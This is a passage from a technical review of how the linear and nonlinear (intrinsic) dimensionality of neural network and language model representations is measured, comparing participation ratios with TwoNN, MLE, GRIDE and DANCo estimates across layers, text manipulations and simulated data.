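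Variance in the last layer of GPT-2 is extremely concentrated. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) gives a participation ratio of 1.4 for GPT-2 small and 1.17 for GPT-2 medium. A ratio of 1.4 means that the first component holds between 71 and 85% of the variance. GPT-2 small is the 124-million-parameter model in Mabrok's table, which gives an MLE estimate of 11.2 for the last layer's intrinsic dimension, eight times the participation ratio. The two numbers come from separate studies, so differences in the texts or the exact point of measurement may contribute to the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of eight.

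GPT-2 needs the other directions to predict text well, despite its low participation ratio. When the researchers kept only the 32 leading principal components of the last layer, its perplexity rose from 29.3 to 269. (A perplexity of 269 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 269 equally likely next tokens.) Three models from other families had last-layer participation ratios of 113, 23 and 31. With 32 components, Pythia and Qwen2.5, two of the models from other families, also had high perplexities, of 276 and 183. The participation ratio evidently doesn't measure how many directions a model needs to predict text.

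### Both measures on the same data

Linear and nonlinear estimates of dimension can be compared fairly only if they come from the same set of representations. *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky et al., 2026) reports both for BGE-large, a model that turns a text into a single vector of 1,024 numbers so that a search engine can find similar texts. On 10,000 embeddings of Wikipedia text, the participation ratio was 158. The Levina–Bickel estimate for the same model was 10.6, about a fifteenth of that.

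A participation ratio of 158 requires many directions of comparable size, and the largest can hold at most 8% of the variance. Barman and colleagues attribute the high ratio to a long tail of small eigenvalues, but that can't be right, since squaring makes small eigenvalues count for almost nothing. They also report a ratio of 124 for BGE-large in another experiment, and an earlier value of about 16 that they computed after discarding the weaker components, so the linear estimate varies widely even for one model.

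Their argument for preferring the local estimate in their application is sound. They study how stored texts interfere with each other when a system retrieves them by similarity. The number of competitors within a small distance of a query depends on how fast the number of points in a small ball grows with its radius, which is what intrinsic dimension describes. Using 158 instead of 10.6 would greatly underestimate the number of close competitors.

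The BGE-large result shows the gap between linear and nonlinear dimensionality only at the output layer, so it gives no information about how the gap changes with depth. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) gives none either, because it averages the participation ratio over layers, but it does compare how the measures change with the prompt. Vera took the centred hidden states at the last position of 200 prompts, for each of three models and three sets of questions. The prompts asked the model to answer at once, to reason step by step, or to ramble about the topic. Where the participation ratio changed most between these instructions, the TwoNN and Levina–Bickel estimates changed in the same direction. With 200 prompts, the participation ratio could not exceed 199.

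The clearest case of linear and nonlinear dimension moving in opposite directions with depth comes from a speech model. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) examines a CTC speech recogniser, which assigns a letter or a blank symbol to each short slice of audio. The paper reports both dimensions for the same representations at layer 15, where the linear dimension peaks, and at layer 17, the last layer.

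| Recordings | Participation ratio, layer 15 | Participation ratio, layer 17 | TwoNN, layer 15 | TwoNN, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 57 | 37 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| Clipped (overloaded) sound | 61 | 38 | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| Telephone coding | 59 | 38 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| Noise | 62 | 41 | 11.0 | 12.0 |

The participation ratio falls by a little more than a third in every row, and a second spectral measure falls by about a quarter. The TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension rises by 9 to 37%. The paper concludes that the final compression is linear: the variance concentrates in fewer directions while the intrinsic dimension is preserved. For clean speech, however, the estimated intrinsic dimension rises by more than a third rather than staying the same.

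It seems more likely that the last layers push groups of slices apart than that they simply stretch a few directions, because a strong continuous stretch tends to lower the neighbour estimate too. A CTC recogniser has to separate the many slices it labels as blank from those that carry a letter. Moving these groups apart concentrates the variance along the directions between them, while each slice's nearest neighbours, which mostly belong to its own group, remain free to spread out.

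## Experiments that alter the text a language model reads

A depth profile, which compares layers on the same texts, can show where a dimension rises but not which property of the texts it depends on. To find that out, researchers keep the model and layer fixed and change the texts. Lee and colleagues did this with artificial sentences, measuring linear and intrinsic dimension on the same representations. They concluded that linear dimension reflects the form of a set of texts and intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning.

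### Sentences with an adjustable number of free choices

All the sentences in the main experiment have 17 words and follow the same template. A typical one would be "The good American teacher feeds the big smooth red dog then hugs the lengthy acceptable Vietnamese banker." The words "the" and "then" are fixed, and each other position is a slot filled from its own list of 50 words. The researchers count 12 slots, though their printed template has 13.

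If every slot is filled independently, a sentence involves 12 free choices, which Lee and colleagues call degrees of freedom. They reduce this number by coupling neighbouring slots. With a coupling of $k=2$, the slots form pairs, and words at the same position on the two lists always appear together. "Good" is always followed by "American", for example, so one choice among 50 pairs replaces two separate choices. Couplings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 leave 12, 6, 4 and 3 free choices. From $k=1$ to $k=4$, the number of possible sentences falls from $50^{12}$ to $50^3=125{,}000$, while every word remains as frequent as before.

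Coupling reduces the variety of both wordings and meanings. To separate these effects, the researchers made a control set for each $k$ by shuffling the words within every sentence, which keeps the words but removes the grammar and overall meaning. This gave eight settings, each with five samples of 10,000 sentences. The models were seven versions of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, along with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. At every layer, the researchers computed the TwoNN estimate and the 99% explained-variance count from the last-token representations.

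### Width, coupling and shuffling

Lee and colleagues averaged the TwoNN estimate and the 99% count over layers and fitted a straight line to each against the width of the Pythia models. The TwoNN estimate was on the order of ten at every width, while the 99% count was much larger and grew in proportion to width. They did the same analysis for excerpts from the Pile, on which Pythia was trained.

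| Text | Increase in 99% count per unit of width | Increase in TwoNN per unit of width |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent, $k=1$ | 0.46 | 0.0023 |
| Coherent, $k=4$ | 0.36 | −0.0003 |
| Shuffled, $k=1$ | 0.62 | 0.0011 |
| Shuffled, $k=4$ | 0.61 | 0.0009 |
| The Pile | 0.81 | 0.0017 |

The researchers regard the TwoNN slopes as practically zero, but across widths from 128 to 5,120, a slope of 0.0017 adds about 9 to an estimate on the order of ten. The trend was statistically significant for the Pile and for shuffled text, but not for coherent sentences. The data don't rule out an effect of width on TwoNN, though width clearly matters far less for it than for the 99% count, since an estimate proportional to width would have grown fortyfold.

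Coupling lowers both measures. In every fully trained model and at every layer, coherent sentences with more free choices had a higher TwoNN estimate and a higher 99% count. However, the TwoNN estimate does not change one-for-one with the number of choices, which falls by 9 from $k=1$ to $k=4$ while the estimate falls by about 25. A slot need not correspond to one coordinate, because 50 animals can differ in size, habitat, danger and many other properties. Also, as Schulte and Rügamer argue, one cannot assume that TwoNN tracks the true intrinsic dimension. The experiment therefore doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that capable models recover the degrees of freedom behind their inputs.

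In almost every model, shuffling lowered TwoNN to a narrow range of low values and raised the 99% count. These changes are differences between shuffled and unshuffled text at the same layer, not trends from one layer to the next. The drop in TwoNN was close to zero for five-word sentences, which have only three free words, and grew with sentence length.

The finding of opposite movement also concerns only the 99% count, not linear dimension in general, because Lee and colleagues chose not to interpret the participation ratio, which was lower than the TwoNN estimate.

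### Compressed size as a measure of form

Lee and colleagues measured form separately from meaning by compressing each set of sentences with gzip, a program that replaces repeated strings of characters with short references. Coupled sentences compress well because they repeat longer strings. Shuffling breaks up these repetitions, so the compressed file is larger. The file size depends only on the wording, not on what the words mean.

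The rank correlation between compressed size and the 99% count was between 0.86 and 1.0 in seven of the nine models, but 0.47 in Pythia-70m and −0.50 in Pythia-160m. The correlations for TwoNN ranged from −0.36 to 0.05, and none was significant. The researchers conclude from these results that linear dimension encodes form and intrinsic dimension encodes meaning. The exact correlations are uncertain because a second table for the 17-word sentences gives 0.98 instead of 0.47 for the count in Pythia-70m, and 0.48 instead of 0.01 for TwoNN in Pythia-6.9b.

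Pythia-160m is an exception because a few units with extremely large values, which the researchers call rogue dimensions, affected the count of principal components more than the variety of the text did. On shuffled text, fewer than 50 components explained 99% of the variance in its middle layers. Raising the threshold to 99.9% reduced the influence of these units.

The near-zero correlations for TwoNN are weaker evidence than they seem, because two effects can cancel. TwoNN rises as the wording becomes more varied, more so among the coherent sets than the shuffled ones, but it falls when coherent text is shuffled. In a hypothetical example, the eight sets rank as follows, with 1 for the lowest value.

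| Set | Rank by compressed size | Rank by TwoNN |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent, $k=4$ | 1 | 1 |
| Coherent, $k=3$ | 2 | 6 |
| Coherent, $k=2$ | 3 | 7 |
| Coherent, $k=1$ | 4 | 8 |
| Shuffled, $k=4$ | 5 | 2 |
| Shuffled, $k=3$ | 6 | 3 |
| Shuffled, $k=2$ | 7 | 4 |
| Shuffled, $k=1$ | 8 | 5 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 84, so the rank correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\times 84}{8\,(8^2-1)}=0.$$

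Yet the correlation is perfect among the four coherent sets and also among the four shuffled ones. The real data show some sign of this too. When Lee and colleagues pooled sentences of all five lengths they had tried, TwoNN correlated with compressed size at 0.5 to 0.6 in the three Pythia models they plotted, while the count correlated with it at 0.9 or more. So TwoNN is also sensitive to form, but less consistently than the count.

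### The change near training step 1,000

Lee and colleagues also followed three Pythia models through training. Before training, sets with more free choices already had higher values of both measures, whether or not the words were shuffled. Around step 1,000, the difference in TwoNN between $k=1$ and $k=4$ nearly vanished for shuffled text. For coherent text, the difference later settled near 25. Scores on tests of reading, common sense and science questions began to rise at about the same time as the change at step 1,000. They infer that TwoNN stops varying with $k$ on shuffled text when the model learns to extract meaning.

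Many things change in a model this early in training, so the timing is only suggestive. Both TwoNN and the 99% count shifted around step 1,000 on shuffled as well as coherent text, so the shift isn't specific to coherent text. The correlation between the count and compressed size was already high before training, so a network with random weights is enough to produce it. The correlation dipped in many layers between about steps 100 and 1,000, then recovered.

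Another, simpler explanation for the low TwoNN estimate on shuffled text is that such text is unlike anything in the training data. Lee and colleagues suggest that this prevents the model from combining the words into a whole. If the model makes little use of the earlier words, the state at the last word will vary less from one sentence to another, and the estimate will fall. Shuffling removes grammar, meaning and familiarity at once, so we can't tell from it which of them matters. Testing grammatical nonsense, such as sentences whose nouns and verbs don't fit together, would at least separate grammar from meaning.

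### How many different words the texts end in

The last-token representation depends heavily on the last token, so differences in the last tokens can distort any comparison between sets of texts. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) estimated intrinsic dimension for passages ending in a noun and passages ending in a preposition. In Qwen3-8B, the noun passages had the higher estimate at nearly every layer, but they ended in more than 2,600 different words and the preposition passages in only about 43. When the researchers used 25 words from each class, with 400 passages per word, the preposition passages had the higher estimate.

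In their main experiment they varied only the number of distinct final nouns. They cut passages of Wikipedia text at a noun in the fourth sentence and assembled eleven sets of 10,000 passages. At one extreme, all 10,000 passages ended in the same noun, and at the other, each ended in a different noun. They applied GRIDE with neighbours $k/2$ and $k$, for values of $k$ from 16 to 512. (Here $k$ is a neighbour rank and not the coupling of slots.)

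Passages that end in the same word tend to have similar last-token representations, so the cloud consists of one clump per word. With $N$ passages and $n$ nouns, each clump contains

$$m=\frac{N}{n}$$

points. If $k$ is smaller than $m$, both neighbours usually lie in the same clump, and the estimate describes how the representation of one word varies with its context. If $k/2$ is at least $m$, both neighbours must belong to other words, and the estimate describes how the words are arranged relative to each other. The change from one to the other begins at $k=m$, or

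$$n=\frac{N}{k}.$$

For $k=128$ this is about 78 nouns. As the number of nouns in a set increased, the estimates fell until that point, then rose and levelled off. Osman and colleagues found the reversal at the predicted point in all eight models they tested. It also appeared when they replaced GRIDE with MLE, and when they mixed nouns with verbs, adjectives and other words.

This explains the result for nouns and prepositions. With 43 prepositions, a clump contains 233 passages on average, more than the 128 neighbours used, but with 2,600 nouns the average is below four. The original comparison therefore measured variation within individual prepositions but the arrangement of thousands of different nouns. In the matched comparison, both estimates measure variation with context, and it seems plausible that a model's state at "of" depends more on the preceding text than its state at a noun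 does.

Osman and colleagues conjecture that, below the transition, sets with fewer nouns have higher estimates because each noun's clump is larger and captures more of the word's variation across contexts. If so, the difference comes from sampling. A noun's contexts vary just as much whether a researcher draws 100 of them or 10,000, but neighbour methods underestimate high dimensions more severely with fewer points.

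The hump in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the transition, so it doesn't depend on a particular variety of final words. In sets close to the transition, a second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers, where the clumps begin to mix. Osman and colleagues consider this peak an artefact. Other studies have also found late peaks, which are worth checking for the same cause.

### What this means for the shuffled sentences

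Each of Lee and colleagues' 10,000 coherent sentences ends in one of 50 job words, so each job word ends about 200 sentences. A shuffled sentence can end in any of its 17 words. About 7,600 of the shuffled sentences would end in one of roughly 650 listed words, with about 12 sentences per word, and the rest would end in "the" or "then". TwoNN uses only a sentence's two nearest neighbours, and for most sentences, coherent or shuffled, both neighbours probably end in the same word as the sentence itself. The noun experiment used at least 16 neighbours, but if its pattern also holds for two, the coherent sentences should have a higher TwoNN estimate than the shuffled ones even if meaning has no effect.

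The final words could also help explain why shuffling raises the 99% count. The centres of 50 clumps span at most 49 linear dimensions, while the centres of 650 clumps can span 649. If the count is proportional to width, as Lee and colleagues report, the slopes for uncoupled sentences imply that shuffling adds about 670 components at a width of 4,096. A few hundred extra directions from the final words would be a large part of that increase. The final words may therefore partly explain both of the opposing changes. Shuffling the first 16 words and leaving the last in place would test this. The effect of coupling isn't confounded in this way, because the coherent sentences end in the same 50 words at every $k$.

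A separate experiment suggests that the final word doesn't fully explain the fall in estimated intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the words of a corpus and then cut it into sequences of 20 tokens. Their ordinary excerpts also stopped at arbitrary points, so the final tokens should be about equally varied in the two sets. The estimate for shuffled text still stayed low through all the layers of all five models. Shuffling a whole corpus also separates words that belong to the same topic, so it disrupts the text more than shuffling within sentences. The rise in the 99% count, however, could still be largely due to the final words.

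### Shuffling the tokens of a single text

The effect of shuffling reverses when the cloud consists of all the tokens of one text. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) applied GRIDE separately to each of 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens. They shuffled a text by cutting it into equal blocks, from 256 tokens down to a single token, and putting the blocks in random order. In the text they examined in detail, smaller blocks gave a higher peak in intrinsic dimension in the early to middle layers. On average over all the texts, complete shuffling also raised the peak.

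Each text contains the same tokens before and after shuffling, so the choice of words can't explain this result. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the tokens of a coherent text share semantic content, which keeps the estimated intrinsic dimension low, and that shuffling raises it by destroying these correlations. Last tokens taken from many unrelated texts have little content in common even before shuffling. Coherent context probably makes their representations differ from each other in more ways, so removing it lowers the estimate.

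Viswanathan and colleagues also found that texts with a higher estimate tend to be harder for the model to predict. To explain the link, they point out that the model turns each state in the last layer into one score per vocabulary token and then converts the scores into probabilities. As a simple example, suppose that these probability distributions are spread evenly over all the ways of dividing probability among $D$ tokens. Their average entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, is then

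$$\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac1j-1\ \approx\ \log D-0.42.$$

The set of such distributions has $D-1$ dimensions, so dimension and uncertainty increase together. In Llama-3-8B, the logarithm of the scores' estimated dimension had a correlation of 0.6 with the average entropy. The link need not be this close in general. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) explains that sequences with the same intrinsic dimension can have very different prediction entropies. The entropy also depends on how densely the vectors for the vocabulary's tokens fill the space around the representations.

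### The same words in a different structure

Changing a sentence's structure while keeping its words avoids many of the problems with shuffling. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, using six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They applied TwoNN to last-token representations of sentence pairs in which linguists or psychologists consider one sentence more complex than the other.

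In one set of sentence pairs, four short clauses such as "the tutor is writing" are joined by either "and" or "that". Using "that" nests each later clause inside the one before it, while "and" only lists them. The two TwoNN profiles overlapped in the early layers. In five of the models they separated around the hump that ordinary text produces or just before it, and in Qwen considerably earlier. From there on, the nested sentences had the higher estimate. The difference was usually smaller with three clauses and weak or absent with two.

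Replacing every "and" with "that" doesn't change the final words or the number of free choices, and it should hardly affect the compressed size. The higher estimate must therefore come from how the model processes the sentence. This shows more convincingly than the shuffled sentences do that TwoNN responds to more than varied wording. Baroni and colleagues also found that in five models, neighbourhoods among the nested sentences predicted those among the matching "and" sentences better than the reverse. They suggest that nested sentences carry roughly the same information as the "and" sentences and also specify, for example, what someone is babbling about.

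Other pairs show that TwoNN reflects more than meaning. One pair matches "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" with "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", which describes the same events. The first sentence is harder for people to process because a clause separates its subject from its verb. Sentences of this kind had higher estimates in the earlier layers, usually up to the hump. The two profiles then merged, and in four of the six models they crossed. If the estimate depended only on meaning, the two kinds of sentence should have had nearly the same profile throughout.

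Baroni and colleagues think the crossover occurs because the representation is taken at the last token, and only the second sentence ends inside a nested clause. A variant supports this explanation. When the nested clause came earlier, as in "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", the estimate did not stay high in the later layers. The estimate therefore partly reflects where the last token falls in the sentence's structure.

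The third contrast was between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. In "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", either person could have given birth. If the friend is replaced by a boy, only the mother could have. The ambiguous sentences tended to have slightly higher estimates, but this difference had no clear link to the hump. The sentences in each pair end the same way but have different nouns near the beginning, so they are less closely matched than the sentences with "and" and "that".

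The more complex sentences were also harder to predict in all three contrasts and all six models. These less predictable sentences generally had higher TwoNN estimates, whereas shuffled sentences had lower ones, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain both results. However, the differences in predictability were small, and a model may process slightly unusual grammar quite differently from a scrambled list of words.

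Baroni and colleagues then removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. Removing a layer tended to change the prediction more often for nested sentences than for those with "and". In four of the six models, the changes were especially frequent when the removed layer was in the hump of high dimension. These layers seem to matter for processing nested sentences, but the experiment doesn't show that their high dimension matters, since removing a layer removes everything it computes.

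The sentences with "and" and those with "that" would also allow a direct test of the claim that linear dimension reflects form. The two sets are almost equally varied in wording, so if the claim is right, their 99% counts should be nearly equal, even in the layers where their TwoNN estimates differ.

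## Tests of the estimators themselves

Nobody knows the true intrinsic dimension of a layer's representations in an image network, so the simplest way to check an estimator is to apply it to artificial data whose dimension is known. Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and MLE on balls of various dimensions, drawing 20 samples of 5,000 uniformly distributed points for each dimension. Both estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew sharply with the true dimension. Changing the number of neighbours in MLE did not remove the shortfall. Placing 50-dimensional balls in spaces of higher and higher dimension made little difference to the estimates, which remained too low. TwoNN is reliable only up to about 20 dimensions, and the peaks in intrinsic dimension in image networks lie far above that.

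### Too few near neighbours

TwoNN and MLE assume that a point's nearest neighbours are close enough for the density of points around them to be constant. In high dimensions, no sample of realistic size has neighbours that close. In a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1, the region within $r$ of the centre contains a fraction $r^d$ of the volume. With $N$ points, the centre's nearest neighbour is therefore about $N^{-1/d}$ away. For 5,000 points, this distance is 0.014 in two dimensions, 0.43 in ten and 0.84 in fifty.

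Around most points, a neighbourhood that large extends past the edge of the data into empty space. The number of neighbours then grows more slowly with distance than $r^d$, so the estimate is too low. Fifty-dimensional data would need $10^{50}$ points for the nearest neighbour to lie within 0.1 of the centre.

For very high dimensions, one can work out roughly how large the error is. Let $N$ points lie evenly over a $d$-dimensional sphere of radius 1. The cosine of the angle between two of them is then roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. For any given point, the largest of these cosines is about $c=\sqrt{2\log N/d}$, and it exceeds the second largest by about $1/\sqrt{2d\log N}$ on average. The squared distance between two points is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the logarithm of the distance ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$ has an average of about

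$$\frac{1}{2(1-c)\sqrt{2d\log N}}.$$

TwoNN returns the reciprocal of this average:

$$\hat d\ \approx\ 2\sqrt{2d\log N}-4\log N.$$

When the true dimension $d$ is much larger than $\log N$, the estimate grows only as the square root of $d$. For $d=1{,}000$, the formula gives about 200 with $N=500$ points, 230 with 5,000 and 250 with 50,000.

A TwoNN estimate can change little with sample size and still be far too low. This weakens a common check, in which researchers such as Ansuini and colleagues repeat TwoNN on random subsets of their data and trust an estimate that hardly changes. In this example, cutting 5,000 points to 500 lowers the estimate by only about an eighth, yet all three estimates are at most a quarter of the true dimension. Stability is better evidence of accuracy for estimates below 20.

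An error of this kind would not change the shape of a depth profile, so it can't explain estimates that rise in layers where, by the Lipschitz theorem, the true dimension cannot increase.

### Calibration against simulated samples

One remedy is to compare the data with simulated samples that have the same shortage of near neighbours. Ceruti and colleagues introduced such a method, DANCo, in 2014. For each candidate dimension, it draws a sample of the same size as the data from a ball of that dimension, then selects the dimension whose sample is most like the data. It compares distance ratios and the angles between the directions from each point to its neighbours, which vary less in higher dimensions. Estimates from distances tend to be too low and estimates from angles too high, so the errors partly cancel.

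In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) keep the two comparisons separate so a researcher can see which one determines the result. They tested ten estimators on 24 artificial surfaces of known dimension, with 20 samples of each.

| Estimator | Mean error | Share of estimates more than 10% off |
|---|---|---|
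| DANCo | 6.3% | 14% |
| TwoNN | 11.1% | 44% |
| MLE | 18.8% | 60% |

The advantage is clear on clean data like this. Whether it carries over to a network depends on how closely a layer's cloud of activations resembles an evenly filled ball at the scale of the sample.

### Noise and the range of distances

Noise usually raises the estimate, whereas a shortage of neighbours lowers it. If a flat sheet of points has slight noise in 100 directions, it looks about 100-dimensional at distances smaller than the noise and two-dimensional at larger ones. Repeating the estimate on smaller random subsets can reveal this, because nearest neighbours are farther apart in a smaller sample. If the estimate falls as the sample shrinks, that is a sign of noise at short range.

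Subsampling becomes less effective at increasing the distances between neighbours as the dimension $d$ rises. Keeping one point in $m$ multiplies those distances by about $m^{1/d}$. Doubling them therefore requires keeping a quarter of the points on a two-dimensional sheet, but only about one in 1,000 in ten dimensions.

GRIDE lets a researcher vary the distance without discarding points, by choosing higher neighbour ranks. If the estimate depends on the rank, no single dimension describes the cloud at all those distances. But the range of distances that a given set of ranks covers shrinks as the dimension grows. The 64th neighbour is about eight times as far away as the first in two dimensions, 1.5 times in ten, and only 9% farther in fifty. In thirty dimensions, quadrupling the rank increases the distance by less than 5%. A long level stretch in a plot of GRIDE estimates against rank can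 therefore cover only a narrow range of distances.

Huang and colleagues measured how much using more distant neighbours helps against noise. They added noise to the 24 surfaces and compared the calibrated method using DANCo's original ratio, which involves the nearest neighbour, with the same method using GRIDE's ratio of the distance to the tenth neighbour to the distance to the fifth. Without noise, the original ratio had a lower mean error (6.8%) than GRIDE's (9.4%). When the noise was 40% of the typical distance to the tenth neighbour, the error was 27.7% with the original ratio and 17.6% with GRIDE's. Noise disturbs the shortest distances most, so methods that rely on the nearest neighbour lose accuracy faster.

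### Correcting the participation ratio

The participation ratio has a sampling error of its own. Write $z_i$ for the centred representation of input $i$, and suppose there are $P$ inputs. The sums of eigenvalues in the participation ratio can be rewritten with dot products, which gives

$$\frac{1}{D_{PR}}=\frac{\frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{i,j}(z_i\cdot z_j)^2}{\left(\frac1P\sum_i\|z_i\|^2\right)^2}.$$

The top line averages over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. Two different inputs usually have a small dot product relative to their lengths, especially if the cloud has many dimensions, while an input paired with itself has the largest possible. These self-pairs make up $1/P$ of all pairs and push the participation ratio down.

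Neuroscientists face the same problem with neurons, because they usually record only some of those in a brain area. If the inputs produce responses of similar overall strength, and the neurons have similar variances, the two errors add up to

$$\frac{1}{\hat D_{PR}}\ \approx\ \frac{1}{D_{PR}}+\frac1P+\frac1Q,$$

where $Q$ is the number of recorded neurons. With a true ratio of 50, 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the result is 25. With 1,000 of each it is about 45.

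*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) removes most of this bias by averaging only over terms in which no input or neuron repeats. Centring complicates the formula because the mean also comes from the sample, so some terms involve four different inputs. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. The corrected estimator recovers the known dimension of artificial data, and its results on brain recordings and a language model's activations do not depend on sample size.

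Noise in recordings also distorts the participation ratio, usually upwards. The 2025 paper corrects for this by using two recordings of the same neurons and inputs. Where the original formula multiplies a response by itself, the corrected one multiplies the response in the first recording by the response in the second. The noise in the two recordings is independent, so it averages out. The paper also describes a local version that estimates intrinsic dimension by giving more weight to points near a chosen centre. This version is less sensitive to noise than TwoNN.

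A researcher can record every unit in an artificial network, so the estimate needs correcting only for the limited number of inputs. Without that correction, the bias flattens depth profiles. If the true participation ratio is 20 in one layer and 200 in another, the uncorrected values with 200 inputs are about 18 and 100, so a tenfold difference becomes less than sixfold. The correction doesn't change how the ratio is defined, so a few dominant directions still lower the ratio.

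### Two networks with a dimension from theory

Theory sometimes predicts a dimension that can be compared with the estimates. Aitken and colleagues studied recurrent networks that sort texts into $N$ classes, a task that requires keeping track of $N-1$ relative scores. They invented a small language with one word of evidence for each class and one neutral word, and trained networks on it with 2 to 10 classes. They then compared five measures: the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance, the participation ratio of the whole cloud, the participation ratio of small neighbourhoods, MLE, and the correlation dimension, which uses the number of pairs of points within a given distance. The variance count and the participation ratio of the whole cloud came closest to $N-1$.

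The shape of these networks' hidden states favours linear measures. The states fill a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle, with one corner for each class. A regular simplex is flat, and by symmetry its $N-1$ covariance eigenvalues are equal, so its participation ratio is exactly $N-1$. Slight variation outside the simplex hardly affects the variance but may disturb the distances between near neighbours. Linear measures would not have this advantage if the states lay on a curved surface.

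Even here, a fixed threshold works only for a limited number of classes. With 21 classes there would be 20 equal eigenvalues, and the first 19 would account for 95% of the variance. Aitken and colleagues foresaw this and also tried a threshold of $N/(N+1)$, which rises with the number of classes.

Chaotic networks provide a harder comparison. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, simulated randomly connected units whose activity never settles down. Over time, the network's state moves onto a limited set of states, the attractor. Its dimension follows from the Lyapunov exponents $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, the average rates at which small differences between two states grow or shrink in different directions. If the first $k$ exponents have a sum of at least zero and adding the next makes the sum negative, the attractor dimension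 is

$$D=k+\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{|\lambda_{k+1}|}.$$

With exponents of 0.5, 0 and −1, for example, the first two add up to 0.5, so the dimension is $2+0.5/1=2.5$. The calculation uses the network's equations instead of distances between sampled points. Engelken and colleagues point out that sample-based methods would need exponentially more data as the dimension grows.

In networks of 1,000 units, the attractor dimension rose as the connections became stronger, peaked below 100 and then declined slightly. The researchers compared it with a linear dimension, the effective number of principal components that hold most of the variance. The linear dimension also rose but then levelled off, at different values for the units' inputs and outputs. The attractor has the same dimension in both, because the outputs are a smooth, invertible function of the inputs (the hyperbolic tangent).

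The comparison confirms in a working network that an invertible nonlinearity can change linear dimension without changing intrinsic dimension, as the mathematics predicts. Engelken and colleagues add that the linear dimension can be higher or lower than the attractor dimension.

### Neighbour distances in three language models

Schulte and Rügamer examined the distances used to compute GRIDE estimates to find out why the estimates rise in language models. They recorded last-token representations of 10,000 Wikipedia texts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. At each layer, they averaged GRIDE over six pairs of neighbours, from the first and second nearest to the 32nd and 64th.

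All the neighbour distances grew with depth. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratio closer to one and raised the estimated dimension. For example, neighbours at distances of 10 and 11 give an estimate of about 10. If both distances grow by 10, to 20 and 21, the estimate rises to about 20. In the later layers, the distances to far neighbours grew slightly faster than those to near ones, and the estimates fell a little.

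Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of the growing distances. They found that the lengths of the vectors, or norms, grew with depth in step with the neighbour distances, except in the last layer, where a final normalisation changes the lengths abruptly. The width can't be the cause, because it is the same in every layer. The average cosine similarity between texts, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction, stayed nearly level, at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a model has to move the last-token states of different texts into different regions to predict what follows each text.

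The growth in norms explains why the distances grow, but it does not explain why their ratios shrink. If a layer doubled every vector, neighbours at 10 and 11 would move to 20 and 22, and the estimate would be the same. The distance between two vectors depends only on their lengths and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\|x\|\,\|y\|\cos\theta.$$

When the average cosine stays constant, distances almost have to grow in proportion to norms. The ratios change only if the norms or cosines among a text's neighbours become more or less similar. This can happen while the average cosine over all pairs of texts stays constant, so a constant average does not rule out the angles as the cause.

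Differences in length seem a weak explanation. Huang and colleagues simulated 70-dimensional Gaussian points and multiplied each by a random factor, so that the lengths varied about as much as they do among photographs of one kind of object. The part of their method that uses only distances still gave an estimate of 71. Schulte and Rügamer found that norms in convolutional networks tend to shrink with depth, yet the estimated dimension rises in the early layers of these networks too.

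A more plausible cause is that layers add new variation. Suppose a layer adds a component to each text's vector in directions the old vectors don't use, and the new components of any two texts are 20 apart. Neighbours at distances of 10 and 11 then move to $\sqrt{100+400}\approx22.4$ and $\sqrt{121+400}\approx22.8$, and the estimated dimension rises from about 10 to nearly 50. The vectors also become longer, so norms and estimates rise together even though neither causes the other. Attention could add this component by bringing in information from earlier words. Rescaling every vector to the same length and computing GRIDE again would show how much of the rise depends on length.

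### Dimension at the scale of the sample

A good reply to Schulte and Rügamer is that an estimate can be useful without matching the dimension that the theorem describes. Let $n(r)$ be the average number of points within a distance $r$ of a point in the cloud. Between two distances $r<R$, the cloud has a dimension of

$$\frac{\log n(R)-\log n(r)}{\log R-\log r}.$$

For example, if the number of neighbours doubles when the radius grows by 7%, the dimension is about 10. This dimension is well defined even for a finite set of texts, and it is the kind that Barman and colleagues needed to study retrieval.

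A dimension measured at a finite scale can rise through a Lipschitz layer. Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum test for future estimators, that estimates should not increase across Lipschitz layers. The test suits estimators that aim at the limit of ever smaller distances, but an exact measurement at the scale of the sample could fail it. Anyone who defends an estimator on these grounds has to accept that a finite-scale dimension is not a count of the coordinates needed to locate a point, and that an invertible rescaling can change it. Researchers who report such a dimension should also give the sample size and the neighbour ranks.

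Better calibration did not remove the rise in the networks Huang and colleagues examined. They cite Schulte and Rügamer's theorem and use their own profiles to study the geometry of the representations and how sensitive the estimates are to calibration. In AlexNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets, their preferred version of the method gave profiles that rose and fell, as TwoNN and MLE did on the same activations. The shortage of near neighbours that calibration is meant to correct therefore doesn't account for this hump.

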